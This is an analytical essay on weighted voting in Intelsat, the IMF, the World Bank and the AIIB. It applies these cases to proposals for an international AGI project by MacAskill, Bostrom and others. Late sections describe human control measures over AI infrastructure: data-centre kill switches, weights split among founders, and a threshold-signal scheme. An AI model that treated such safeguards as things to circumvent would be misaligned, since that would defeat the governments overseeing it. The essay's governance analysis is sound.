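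But they might have stayed even under worse rules. In the 1970s few countries could build satellites, and most had no other way to reach so much of the world by satellite. Europe proposed its own system in 1979, even though votes already followed use. Supporters of regional satellites had wanted more contracts for their own industries and more control over their communications. A few extra votes on Intelsat's Board would have done little for either aim.

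The other reading is that competition and technology decided the outcome and the votes hardly mattered. That reading better explains why the treaty organisation ended. The United States went ahead after all 108 other members had voted against it, and cables would have taken much of the telephone traffic whatever the Board decided.

But the other members' opposition had some effect. An FCC official told the GAO that the United States had kept the new satellite companies out of the public telephone network because it thought this was necessary to win Intelsat's approval. Intelsat's members were therefore protected from satellite rivals in their largest market for several years, although competition from cables removed much of the benefit.

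The voting rule probably prevented quarrels over shares, even though the US share fell so far. It could not stop members from using other systems that served them better. Because votes followed use, members that moved their traffic elsewhere lost votes to those that still depended on Intelsat.

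## Why the three bodies adjusted at different speeds

Intelsat adjusted its members' voting shares every year under its 1971 agreement. The IMF's members last agreed to move votes between countries in 2010, and the World Bank's in 2018. The table compares the rules, with separate columns for Intelsat's interim and permanent terms.

| | IMF | World Bank (IBRD) | Intelsat, 1964 terms | Intelsat, 1971 terms |
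|---|---|---|---|---|
| What earns votes | Quota, plus basic votes | Shares, plus basic votes | Quota, based mainly on forecast telephone traffic | Measured use of the satellites |
| How often weights change | Review at least every five years, often with no change in shares | Review every five years, with no change in 2020 or 2025 | When countries joined, or when members declined to pay extra costs | Every year |
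| Who must consent to a change | Members with 85 percent of the votes, and each member whose quota changes | Members with 75 percent of the votes; any member can buy enough new shares to keep its percentage | For new permanent terms, two-thirds of members with two-thirds of quotas | Nobody |
| Votes needed to block major decisions | More than 15 percent | More than 25 percent for new shares, more than 15 percent for amendments | More than 26.5 percent at first | More than a third, normally held by at least four governors |
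| How far votes lag | China has 6.1 percent of votes and 17.7 percent of world output | China has 5.7 percent of votes and 17.7 percent of world output | American officials expected a large gap between quotas and use by 1969 | About a year |

China's share of the votes in both the IMF and the Bank is about a third of its share of world output. The United States' share of IMF votes is about two-thirds of its share of output. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, add that low-income and lower-middle-income countries have a larger share of the votes than of output at market exchange rates. Matching votes exactly to output would therefore shift voting share from many poor countries to the United States and China, the two largest economies.

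The IMF and the Bank are now about equally far behind in adjusting to China's growth, and Intelsat is the exception. In the 1980s, however, the Bank raised Japan's voting share much faster than the IMF did.

### Lipscy's theory of outside options

The political scientist Phillip Lipscy (2017) argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* that how quickly an organisation changes depends on how easily its members can get what it offers elsewhere. He takes the idea from the economics of industries, where competition makes firms change their prices and quality. Among international organisations, competition changes what a dissatisfied member can threaten when it bargains.

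A rising member can credibly threaten to leave or withhold its money only if its best alternative is about as good as staying. Otherwise the other members can keep their votes and wait. An organisation with rivals therefore has to adjust or risk becoming irrelevant as members leave, while one without rivals can remain important for decades even if many of its members consider it unfair.

Many lenders compete to finance development. A government with money to spare can lend it directly or set up a bank with like-minded countries, and willing borrowers are easy to find. Good Authority, a political science website, counted two dozen multilateral development banks in 2015.

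Rescuing countries from financial crises is harder to copy. Lipscy notes that the lender must monitor the whole financial system and have enough money ready at short notice. It must also impose unpopular conditions, which governments can accept more easily from a body to which nearly every country belongs. Each new member adds money, information or political cover, so the IMF becomes more useful as it grows. Economists call this a network effect, and a new rival would start without it. Good Authority cites the failure of a proposed Asian Monetary Fund. It also notes that in financial crises South Korea and Indonesia turned to the United States and global institutions rather than the Chiang Mai agreement, under which East Asian governments promise to lend one another currency.

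Established powers can use outside options too, though results may be slow even when they carry out a threat to leave. In an interview for Stanford News Service's *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, Lipscy says the United States won better voting rules in the International Fund for Agricultural Development by threatening to withdraw its funding. It had less success at UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, where it paid the largest share of the budget but had one vote like every other member. It demanded that major decisions have the support of the main contributors, and left when the other members refused. According to Lipscy, serious reform came only in 1999, and the United States stayed away for nearly twenty years.

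### Japan and China at the IMF and the World Bank

Lipscy's article *Explaining Institutional Change* tests the theory by comparing the IMF with the World Bank. It treats the two as having identical members and internal rules, so any difference in how their votes changed should come from the kind of work they do. One of its measures divides a country's share of the votes by its share of world GDP. On this measure, Germany, Italy and Japan still lagged behind the wartime Allies at the IMF more than half a century after the war. Votes at the Bank adjusted much faster to changes in members' power.

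Japan provides the clearest example. In the early 1980s it began a campaign at the World Bank and the IMF for more votes, more Japanese staff and recognition of its own ideas about development, and threatened to withhold money if it failed. Lipscy finds that it reached its goals much faster at the Bank. In 1980 Japan ranked only fifth in IMF votes, although it had the world's second-largest economy. According to *The Tragedy of International Organizations in a World Order in Turmoil*, a paper from ECIPE, a Brussels research centre, IMF members agreed in the early 1990s to give Japan more weight. The remaining difference is modest, with Japan holding 6.83 percent of the votes under the Bank's 2018 agreement and 6.14 percent at the IMF.

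The IMF's and the World Bank's rules are similar but not identical, which weakens the comparison. In the 1980s the United States could on its own block a change in IMF quotas, but not an issue of new shares at the Bank. A theory based only on vetoes would therefore also predict that Japan would do better at the Bank.

The pre-emptive right of the Bank's members works the other way. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Why the World Bank's Governance Reform Is Stuck*, it makes a real change in shares almost impossible without near-unanimous agreement. Japan could bargain its way past that obstacle because it was paying for much of the IDA, and the United States also got the 1989 amendment that protected its veto. Lipscy's theory explains this bargain better than a comparison of thresholds does.

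China's record fits the theory less well. If outside options were the main cause, China's gains should have been larger at the Bank throughout. Kaya finds that in the reforms of 2008 to 2010, Brazil, China and India turned their economic growth into votes more successfully at the IMF than at the Bank. China's IMF quota share was to rise by 2.7 percentage points, while its share of the Bank's votes rose by 1.67 points. China gained another 1.26 points at the Bank in 2018, which brought the two totals almost level.

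Kaya attributes the difference to what the leading states think each body is for and how members pay for it. The IMF lends mostly its members' money, while the IBRD raises its money on the bond markets, so the IMF has more reason to care which members are growing. Leading states may also disagree about whether the Bank should serve middle-income countries, which affects how willing they are to give those countries votes.

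The timing also matters, because both reforms followed a financial crisis that began in the United States, and the leading members then had reason to fear for the two bodies' legitimacy. Organisations sometimes offer small concessions in votes or staff posts at such times, even to members with no alternative. That could explain why both bodies changed at the same time, but not why the IMF changed more.

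### Intelsat's early reform

Lipscy's book also covers Intelsat, whose last two decades fit his theory well. As private satellites and cables gave members other ways to carry their traffic, Intelsat loosened its restrictions on rivals and then became a company.

Intelsat's voting rules changed too early for this explanation to hold. Members agreed on the new rules in 1971, more than a decade before private companies applied to compete. Europe still lacked its own launcher, and few countries could build satellites. Intelsat also had network effects, since a ground station is useful only if there is another at the other end of the call. In these respects early Intelsat resembled the IMF more than the Bank. On this theory, the United States should have been able to keep its veto, but it gave the veto up.

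The theory can explain Intelsat's adjustment only if it counts rivals that did not yet exist, but then it cannot explain why the IMF has been so slow. The prospect of European satellites and launchers probably helped shift votes at Intelsat, as did the other members' ability to withhold money and telephone connections. But IMF members can also withhold money and talk about founding a rival.

### Automatic changes and changes that need a vote

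Intelsat's votes moved faster than the IMF's, but the two bodies differed in so many ways that all the explanations fit this fact. Comparing Intelsat before and after 1973 is more useful, because the organisation and its work stayed the same. Its quotas did not follow traffic before 1973. Afterwards, it recalculated members' votes every year, so the US share could fall from a majority to 23 percent by 1985 without anyone having to threaten to leave.

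The IMF and the Bank have formulas too, but applying them takes a vote, which makes reform difficult. Vestergaard and Wade note that the Bank has repeatedly endorsed the principle that shares should reflect members' weight in the world economy, although its Articles don't require it. At the time of the Bank's 2025 review, according to the Development Committee, the 45 under-represented members held 47.5 percent of the shares and the other 144 held 52.5 percent, more than the formula would give them. Even if all 45 agreed to issue new shares, they would need support from over-represented members with more than a quarter of the votes.

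The IMF's quota formula would reduce the shares of the United States and Japan, and the combined share of the euro area and Britain. Together these members hold half the quotas, far more than they need to block a change. Intelsat recalculated shares every year and did not need approval from the members whose shares fell.

Intelsat's members could also agree more easily on what to count. Satellite use can be metered, and a member had little reason to exaggerate its use because a larger share meant a larger bill. IMF members disagree about what their formula should measure, so an automatic rule would only shift their dispute to the formula.

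The automatic rule explains why votes moved quickly after 1973 better than it explains why members adopted it. The American position mattered most to its adoption. The United States had proposed linking shares to use, and its negotiators expected its share to fall anyway. No member with a veto at the IMF has made a comparable offer.

### Deadlines and legislatures

Intelsat's 1964 agreement required a conference on permanent terms within five years. The IMF and the Bank also have to review their shares every five years, so a deadline alone can't explain the difference in speed. In all three bodies, the existing shares stay in place if the members fail to agree. After two reviews without a realignment, the Bank's board has promised to consider how to prepare better for the 2030 review.

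Intelsat's conference had a much wider agenda than an IMF review. The 1964 terms were openly temporary, so Intelsat's members could trade concessions on votes, management, contracts and regional satellites. IMF reviews concentrate on quotas, where one member's share can rise only if another's falls. The oil exporters' gains in the 1970s are a partial exception, because the members were also amending the Articles and could offer the United States a higher voting threshold in return.

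The need for approval by legislatures explains some of the IMF's delay. A 2006 article by J. Lawrence Broz and Michael Hawes on how Congress finances the Fund links the Fund's decisions to the interests of large American banks. A bank with loans in a country that might default benefits when the IMF has more money to lend, but gains little from a larger Chinese vote. If banks are the IMF's main supporters in Washington, Congress should find it easier to approve money than a change in voting shares. Its quick approval of the 2020 loan commitment supports this explanation, though the pandemic also helped. Its delay over the 2023 increase counts against it, because that increase leaves voting shares unchanged.

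Delays in Congress do not explain why members agreed to such small changes in quota shares. If Congress had approved the 2010 reform immediately, China would have reached 6.4 percent of quotas sooner, but the formula would still give it more than twice that share. In the review that ended in 2020, the American administration refused any quota increase before there was a proposal for Congress to consider. A legislature can only delay or reject what governments have negotiated, although governments may ask for less if they expect opposition at home.

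Blomberg and Broz (2014) explain the small size of the changes differently. They model the IMF as insurance, in which rich countries pay in and poor ones draw money out when they run short of foreign currency. The rich lenders are reluctant to give borrowers more control, while developing countries, which make up 85 percent of the membership, consider their voice too small. Power in the model includes both voting shares and influence that doesn't come from votes.

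On this view, a rising lender should gain votes more easily than a rising borrower. Japan was a major donor when it won more votes at the Bank in the 1980s, while China was still borrowing from the Bank when it asked for more. The Bank plans for China to stop borrowing in 2031, which will allow a fairly good test of this view. If the other members still refuse to raise China's share after that, its borrowing was not the main obstacle.

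### What a vote is worth

Members may have cared less about votes in Intelsat, which they used to decide which satellites to buy and who built them. Lipscy argues that influence at the IMF gets the United States more support for its allies in a crisis and reduces the risk to American economic interests abroad. Prestige matters too, and in July 1944 the *New York Times* reported that governments at Bretton Woods cared more about their rank than about the exact amount of foreign exchange their quotas would give them.

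However, Intelsat looked important to its founders. Britain and France called the political stake enormous in 1964. At the World Bank, Japan has resisted falling behind China even though a few tenths of a percentage point of voting power would rarely change a decision. Prestige seems to explain this resistance better than money does, and nobody treated satellite traffic as a measure of a great power's standing.

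In *The Global Democratic Deficit*, a paper from the World Inequality Lab in Paris, Paula Druschke and Gastón Nievas collected data on contributions, votes and spending for more than 60 international organisations from 1920 to 2024. The data can be used to estimate what countries pay for votes and what they may gain from them. Druschke and Nievas find that the poorest fifth of countries pay about 26 times as much, relative to GDP, for 1 percent of the IMF's votes as the richest fifth do.

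Much of this follows from the fixed price of a vote. If 1 percent of the votes costs *P* and a country's GDP is *G*, the burden as a share of GDP is *P*/*G*, so a country with a tenth of the GDP bears ten times the burden for the same share of the votes. Even if the price were lower, poor countries could not buy as many votes as they liked, because the members decide how large each quota may be.

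Druschke and Nievas find that high-income countries hold about 70 percent of the IMF's votes, and the G7 about 41 percent. A citizen of a rich country has roughly 14 times as much voting power as a citizen of a poorer one. An older theory of alliances held that large members pay more than their fair share because they have the most to lose if the common effort fails. Druschke and Nievas argue that the reverse is true at the IMF, an "exploitation of the poor by the rich", since poorer members pay more relative to their economies and have less control.

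Poor countries have few votes for their populations, but Nordquist and Christoph found that their share of votes is larger than their share of world output. China, with its large population and large economy, is under-represented on both measures.

The paper also examines where the money goes. It counts a developing country as aligned with the G7 if it is in the top quarter for cooperation agreements with G7 members over five years. In its most recent comparison, these countries received:

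| Lender | Share of funds | Share of developing countries' GDP | Share of developing countries' population |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank (IBRD) | About 70 percent | 48 percent | 52 percent |
| IMF | 67 percent | 3 percent | 6 percent |

At the United Nations, where money brings less formal power, only about 20 percent of funds go to countries aligned with the Security Council's permanent members. That is much closer to the aligned countries' share of population and output.

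The IMF's figures are striking but hard to interpret, because it lends mainly to countries in crisis and a few very large loans can dominate its total. Governments may also sign agreements with rich countries because they hope for help. To account for this, Druschke and Nievas compared the same countries over time and looked at what happened when elections changed their governments. They still found a strong link between alignment and funding, but they describe it as systematic rather than strictly causal.

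If large shareholders can steer money towards their partners, they lose more than prestige when they give up votes. The paper therefore supports the idea that higher stakes slow reform at the IMF and the Bank. It is weaker evidence about why those two adjusted at different speeds, because both send most of the money to aligned countries.

### China's own bank

China's Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) is a new test of Lipscy's theory. It opened in 2016 with 57 founding members, including Britain, France, Germany and Italy, which joined against American wishes. The United States and Japan stayed out.

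China had complained that its growth had not brought it enough influence over Western-led lenders. According to Free China Post's *China’s Status Deficit and the Debut of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2019), an early plan would have given China half the shares in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, but China let other members dilute its stake to about 26 percent of the votes. The bank's most important decisions need 75 percent, so China can block them alone. At exactly 26 percent, China would lose its veto if total votes grew by 4 percent and it received none of the new votes.

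China thus gave itself a veto at the new bank much like the one it faced at the IMF. Callaghan and Hubbard (2016) observe that China can block more kinds of decisions there than the major shareholders can at the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank. They consider China's instinct to keep control the biggest risk to the bank, but they also see why it shared some control. A railway from China to India, for example, would have to cross Myanmar, and countries along such a route may accept money from an international bank more readily than from Beijing. The United States had a similar reason to share Intelsat.

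China also founded the New Development Bank with Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. The founders chose equal voting shares, which prevented any one of them from dominating the bank and, as Free China Post puts it, kept it from ever being China's own project.

China's behavior fits Lipscy's theory. It built rival institutions in development lending, where entry is easy, but kept working within the IMF and the World Trade Organization. It is less clear that competition then forced the World Bank to change.

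Some borrowers began fewer infrastructure projects with the World Bank after the AIIB opened in 2016. Researchers followed 155 World Bank borrowers from 1992 to 2019, including 31 developing countries that had helped found the AIIB. Because the founders had followed a different trend even before 2016, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many projects they would have begun without the AIIB. After it opened, the founders began about 0.66 fewer a year than estimated, a drop of 22 percent. As a check, the researchers reran the model as if the AIIB had opened in 2014 and found almost no effect before 2016.

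Other kinds of World Bank project did not decline, and there was no convincing evidence that the United States was punishing the AIIB's founders. Some founders had cut back on World Bank projects before they borrowed from the AIIB, perhaps to press the World Bank for reform. But the effect had weakened by 2019, and the evidence was too uncertain to establish that the amount of money lent had fallen.

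Xu argues that China's new banks put pressure on the older lenders to adapt. The World Bank's 2018 share increase fits this view, since China received most of the gain two years after the AIIB opened. But the World Bank also wanted more capital, and its members had promised regular reviews since 2010. If competition had been the main cause, further changes would have been likely as the AIIB grew. By 2022 the AIIB had approved more than a hundred members, yet the World Bank's 2020 and 2025 reviews did not reallocate any votes.

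The US Congress approved the IMF's 2010 reform in December 2015, a few weeks before the AIIB opened. Worry about China's new bank may have helped the reform pass, but it can't explain the size of the new shares, because the members had settled them five years earlier. The next quota increase the members agreed on, in 2023, left China's share unchanged. A development bank gives China little leverage over a crisis lender, so Lipscy's theory can more easily explain the IMF's lack of movement than the World Bank's.

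## Proposals for a shared AI project with weighted votes

In March 2025 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought proposed early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can match the best human experts at almost any economically valuable intellectual work. MacAskill later set out a detailed design and a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and could pass most decisions alone and, on one reading of the draft treaty, even the most important ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather spread influence through company shares, and several other authors want a project without the United States.

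### The case for copying Intelsat

Earlier proposals mostly drew on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is a useful addition, because they expect AGI to have mainly commercial uses but also to matter a great deal to governments. They take Intelsat as proof that states can build such a technology together, and that a country able to build it alone may still gain from partners.

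Intelsat was also quick to set up. The interim agreements came two years after the American law of August 1962, and worldwide coverage came eight years after the first public commitment in May 1961. The United States hurried to beat AT&T's planned system and new transatlantic cables that might have made satellites unprofitable. It also kept the first negotiations to a small group.

An AI project might have even less time. If AGI is less than five years away, a few allies could agree on interim terms and put off the disputes they can't settle quickly. These founders might have full access to the technology, and other countries could join later with less access. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that leaving China out has a drawback, since including it could reduce racing and the risk of war.

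Weighted votes with supermajorities would keep the leading country in control while giving its allies some say. The leading country would accept less influence later in return for control over early decisions. The United States made this trade in Intelsat to control the choice of satellite, and the country leading an AI project might care as much about which systems to build first and which uses to forbid.

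The United States accepted this trade in Intelsat when everyone expected its technical lead to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar note that if its dominance in AI grows instead, it may be less willing to give up influence later. Europe's bargaining position improved because it learned to build satellites while Comsat ran Intelsat. If advanced AI speeds up the development of its successors, US allies could have less to bargain with at the renegotiation than at the start. They would then have trouble holding the United States to its promise of better terms.

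### How AI differs from satellites

The stakes are much higher for AI than for satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar put the satellite communications market at about 23 billion dollars and the AI market at over 600 billion, and AGI could in principle do every kind of work. They think this could make allies more willing to accept terms that favour the United States, because even a small share would be worth an enormous amount. It could also make governments fight harder over control, since a country outvoted on AGI might lose much more than a satellite contract.

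Military uses also matter more for AGI than they did for Intelsat. Armed forces built separate satellites for their secret traffic, which left Intelsat mostly commercial. AGI could help with intelligence analysis, cyber operations, drones and weapons research, and a single model might serve for all of them. American export controls limited Intelsat's access to military satellite technology, and they could make sharing AI legally difficult even for governments that wanted to share it.

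Private companies lead AI development and own almost all the specialised chips. In the 1960s, by contrast, the American government had developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled the launchers. Governments also had at least half a century of experience treating communications networks as strategic assets. They could therefore promise one another a satellite system with some confidence of delivering it.

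The United States did not need its allies' technology for Intelsat, but for AI chips it depends on the manufacturer TSMC in Taiwan and on ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. This gives the allies more bargaining power than they had then, though MacAskill and Hadshar warn that it could also slow the negotiations.

### MacAskill's design

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand form the "Five Eyes", which already share intelligence. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea matter to the supply of chips. He leaves out Taiwan, despite its chipmaker TSMC, to make it easier for China to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would stop training the most advanced models elsewhere without its permission.

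| Holder | Percent of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15 | Yes |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10 | Unclear |
| Later buyers, in stages | 23 | Governments only |

Countries in good standing are those that neither train such models without permission nor attack members. They would divide half of their equity equally and the other half by population. It is unclear whether they would have votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members would have none.

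A country needs more than 1 percent of the investment for a seat on the board of governors. The eight allies would together hold 15 percent, an average of just under 1.9 percent each. If they split it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would almost certainly hold too little for a seat.

Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States can pass them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds. In the draft treaty, these include choosing the company that develops AGI, limiting the goals and behaviour the company builds into it, deploying a model, releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and amending the treaty.

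The United States can block any major decision by itself. Whether it can pass one by itself depends on how much of the other equity carries votes. Call 1 percent of all equity a point, and suppose other countries have *x* points of voting equity. The United States has two-thirds of the votes alone if

52 / (52 + *x*) ≥ 2/3, or *x* ≤ 26.

The eight allies have only 15 points. If the reserved equity carries no votes, the United States would start with 52 of 67 votes, or 77.6 percent, and could pass any major decision alone, including a treaty amendment. It would need a partner only after other governments had bought more than 11 points.

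| Who votes besides the nine founders | Threshold | United States needs from others | Others need to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders of all the reserved and purchased equity | Two-thirds of 100 points | 14.7 of their 48 points | More than 33.3 points |
| Governments that have bought all 23 points | Two-thirds of 90 points | 8 of their 38 points | More than 30 points |
| Nobody | Two-thirds of 67 points | Nothing | Impossible |
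| Nobody, but the threshold counts all equity | Two-thirds of 100 points | 14.7 of their 15 points | More than a third of a point |

In the last row, the threshold is a share of all equity, including equity that carries no vote, much as the IMF's special majorities are a share of all votes, including those that nobody casts. Equity held by companies then has the same effect as a permanent vote against, and almost every founder has a veto. The draft treaty does not settle which total applies. MacAskill elsewhere gives the United States 52 percent of the votes, which fits the first row. In that row, the United States needs about 31 percent of the other members' votes to reach the threshold, close to the 32 percent that Comsat needed in 1964.

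The main text of the design also requires at least two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. MacAskill leaves this second test out of the draft treaty. Under it, the United States would need the support of five of its eight allies, so any four allies could block a decision, however little equity they held. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do so together, as could the four chip countries. The Five Eyes would need the support of at least one chip country to pass a decision.

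When only the founders vote and the threshold counts only their equity, the United States has all the voting power, as measured by the Banzhaf index, unless the second test also applies. With that test, a major decision passes in 93 of the 512 ways the founders can split between yes and no. The United States is decisive in all 93 and each ally in 35, which gives the United States about 25 percent of the power and each ally 9.4 percent.

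The draft treaty's list of major decisions omits some important ones. A member needs the project's approval to train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations, and the project may change this limit. Neither approving such training nor changing the limit is on the list, so the United States could apparently do both alone.

The draft treaty has no rule for recalculating shares as members' contributions change. New members can buy the equity set aside for them, but any other change would presumably need an amendment, which the United States can block. The whole treaty is interim, like Intelsat's 1964 terms. Permanent terms are due within five years after AGI is developed, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. The allies might therefore have to wait until after AGI exists to negotiate a larger share, and by then the decisions they most wanted to influence could already have been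 made.

MacAskill calls the design a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. The gaps are easy to fix in the written design, but the allies would need to insist on the changes.

### Bostrom's company shares

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more companies whose shares investors around the world could buy. The host government, probably the United States, would set the rules for these companies. Foreign governments, including rivals, could invest too.

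The shares need not carry equal votes. Bostrom gives an example of three classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If these made up 90, 9 and 1 percent of the shares, the last class would receive 1 percent of the profits but have about 85 percent of the votes. Anyone might buy the first class, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Founders and other key parties could receive the shares with the most votes.

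He also suggests a possible limit of about 20 percent on any one foreign country's shares. If votes matched shares, one country at the limit could block only decisions that needed more than 80 percent of the vote. Two such countries together could block a decision that needed two-thirds.

The American government could exercise a veto without owning shares. It could ban a product, stop development until a company met safety standards, or insist on vetting staff. Bostrom sees this as a kind of dual veto, because both the company and its host government would have significant power. Other governments could vote as shareholders, regulate AI in their own markets and apply diplomatic pressure. As a last resort, they could seize data centres on their territory.

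Bostrom thinks his model would be faster to set up than an Intelsat for AI, because it relies on existing company law and needs little or no government money. It should also suit the companies already in the lead. Wealthy and influential Americans who owned shares would have a personal reason to oppose a government seizure.

Bostrom defends the model as fairer than a purely American state project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and values near 1 mean extreme concentration, he estimates 0.96 for the state project and 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. The difference is modest, and it may not apply to voting power if some shares carry a thousand times as many votes as others. The comparison also doesn't count against an Intelsat for AI, which would have foreign members too. Bostrom accepts that other countries might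 find an Intelsat more legitimate, and might prefer profits that the United States could not tax.

### Projects without the United States

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable talent and computing power but not enough to keep up with the leaders on their own. By the paper's figures, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Under the proposal, member states would oversee appointed leaders who can act quickly. The paper leaves the terms of membership largely to the founders.

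The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a shared European AI project that would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over its first three years. National representatives would sit on its board and make the strategic decisions. They would have little say over daily work, partly because each country might otherwise steer money to its own industry. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join alongside EU countries.

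Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely core of a project costing about 500 billion dollars over four years. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access but would not get full voting rights, so that the core could still make decisions. He also wants members to commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance, in a form they can't take back, because he expects the United States to try to buy off individual members.

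Leicht does not allocate votes among the core members. If votes were weighted by economic size and the European Union voted as a bloc, it would easily outvote Canada and Australia together. The smaller members would then need the same kind of protection against the EU that America's allies need in MacAskill's design.

Leicht doubts that governments will take on a project this large. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers can't match the United States or China in every part of AI, and should not give up valuable partnerships. But the possibility of a separate project could help them bargain. MacAskill lists an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker, among the threats that could persuade the United States to share.

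### Who would vote when private companies lead

The proposals give AI companies very different roles:

| Proposal | Who votes | Role of AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Governments, by equity | Contractors, and investors without votes |
| Bostrom | Shareholders, by number and class of share | Develop and own the AI |
| Centre for Future Generations | Representatives of member countries | Partners and advisers |
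| Leicht | Governments of the core members | Sources of staff and technology for a new, mostly state-owned company |

Under MacAskill's design, the company that built AGI would have no vote on how to use it, but would still know far more about the system than the governments overseeing it. As Intelsat's manager, Comsat had a similar advantage, and it also held 61 percent of the votes. The draft treaty does not specify which American body would cast the country's votes. If Washington gave them to a company, as it did with Comsat, and the project hired the same company, that company would have both the votes and the greater knowledge.

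The leading companies may also refuse to become contractors. Bostrom expects them to prefer running their own projects. MacAskill hopes to attract them by paying for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise expect. Governments could ban independent projects, but they would then have to close or take over some of their most valuable companies.

### Objections to a shared project

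Sharing an AI project could spread dangerous technology. Bostrom raises this problem for a CERN-style project, where staff from many countries would make it hard to stop spies from stealing ideas, code or models. A smaller membership would help. So would separating votes from access, since a government can vote on whether to deploy a model without having a copy of it. MacAskill would encrypt the weights and give each founder only a part, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them. The Centre for Future Generations would keep its most sensitive work in secure facilities with very few outside partners. Some risk remains, because members can't vote sensibly on a model unless they know what it can do, and that knowledge may be sensitive too.

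Another objection is that a country with 52 percent of the votes has little need for partners. MacAskill answers that partners could offer money and researchers, and give the United States first claim on advanced chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, supply China instead, or close their markets to American AI. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely now, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close.

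He adds that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. That makes it easier to win support for the project in Washington but gives the allies less reason to pay for it. The allies would have a real check on the United States only if major decisions needed the consent of six founders, or if enough other governments bought votes.

Votes may also have little effect if one country controls the hardware. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns. According to Leicht, the government did not seriously consider the effect on allies, who lost access too. A treaty might have forced the US to consult them, but in 1985 the US ignored the objections of all 108 other members of Intelsat.

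MacAskill would therefore put half the project's computing power outside the United States and give the founders' leaders access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. He suspects that the United States might refuse. As a milder option, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

Bostrom suggests a technical version of a blocking minority. Each of *M* countries would regularly send a coded message, and the data centres would run only while at least *N* messages arrived. Any *M* − *N* + 1 countries could stop the data centres by withholding their messages. With nine countries and *N* set at four, six would have to do so. Such a switch is harder to ignore than a vote, but it can't recover a stolen model or shut down chips outside the project, and most of the world's AI chips are under American control.

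The broadest objection is that centralising AI development is unwise. MacAskill and Hadshar leave this question open, and accept that their model would be irrelevant if centralisation were both undesirable and avoidable. Compared with regulated private companies, a single project could reduce innovation and make it easier for someone to abuse the power it created. But a developer without close rivals could pause to test a dangerous system without losing a race. Bostrom takes no side on whether one company or several would be better, because competition is useful if AGI is an ordinary technology but risky if developers need time for safety work.

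MacAskill tentatively favours an international project but has become more hesitant. He now thinks it is more likely that AI progress will be less explosive than he feared, and that commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI safe. He also argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member will demand protection from the others. This argument is good for a project whose members can block one another's decisions, but much weaker under the draft treaty, which could let the United States pass even major decisions alone.

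## Voting rules for members whose contributions will change

MacAskill's draft treaty has no rule for changing votes as contributions change. A hypothetical AI project with five members shows how much depends on that rule. Member A pays for just over half of the project at the start. Later it pays for about a third, and B pays for almost as much.

| Percent of contributions | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
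| At the start | 52 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Later | 34 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

### Four rules for the same five members

Suppose ordinary decisions need more than half of the votes and major decisions need two-thirds. The members could set their votes in four ways:

- Fixed weights stay at the starting percentages until members with 85 percent of the votes agree to change them.
- A yearly reset makes each member's votes equal to its latest contribution.
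- A capped reset does the same, but nobody can cast more than 40 percent of the votes. The other members share any excess equally, and any four members can pass a decision whatever their votes. Intelsat's 1971 rules were similar, with an override by all governors but three.
- Interim weights stay at the starting percentages until a set date, when they expire.

Under the capped reset, the starting votes would be 40, 21, 15, 13 and 11. Later, no member contributes more than 40 percent, so the cap has no effect.

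The table lists the smallest groups that can pass or block a major decision. The last column shows how many of the 32 possible splits of the members into supporters and opponents would pass the decision. The bottom two rows use a threshold of 85 percent instead of two-thirds.

| Rule and date | Can pass | Can block | Ways to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or interim weights at either date, or yearly reset at the start | A and B; A and two of C, D and E | A; B and two of C, D and E | 12 |
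| Yearly reset, later | A, B and one other; A, C, D and E | A; B and one other; C, D and E | 8 |
| Capped reset, at the start | A, B and one other; A, C and D; any four | A and one other; B with C or D; C, D and E | 10 |
| Capped reset, later | A, B and one other; any four | A or B with one other; C, D and E | 9 |
| Yearly reset at 85 percent, at the start | A, B and two others | A; B; two of C, D and E | 4 |
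| Yearly reset at 85 percent, later | A, B, C and one other | A; B; C; D and E | 3 |

With fixed weights, A can still pass ordinary decisions alone after its contribution has fallen to 34 percent. B then pays about two and a half times as much per vote as A. Matching votes to contributions would reduce A's voting share by 18 percentage points and no other member's share would fall, but A can block the change.

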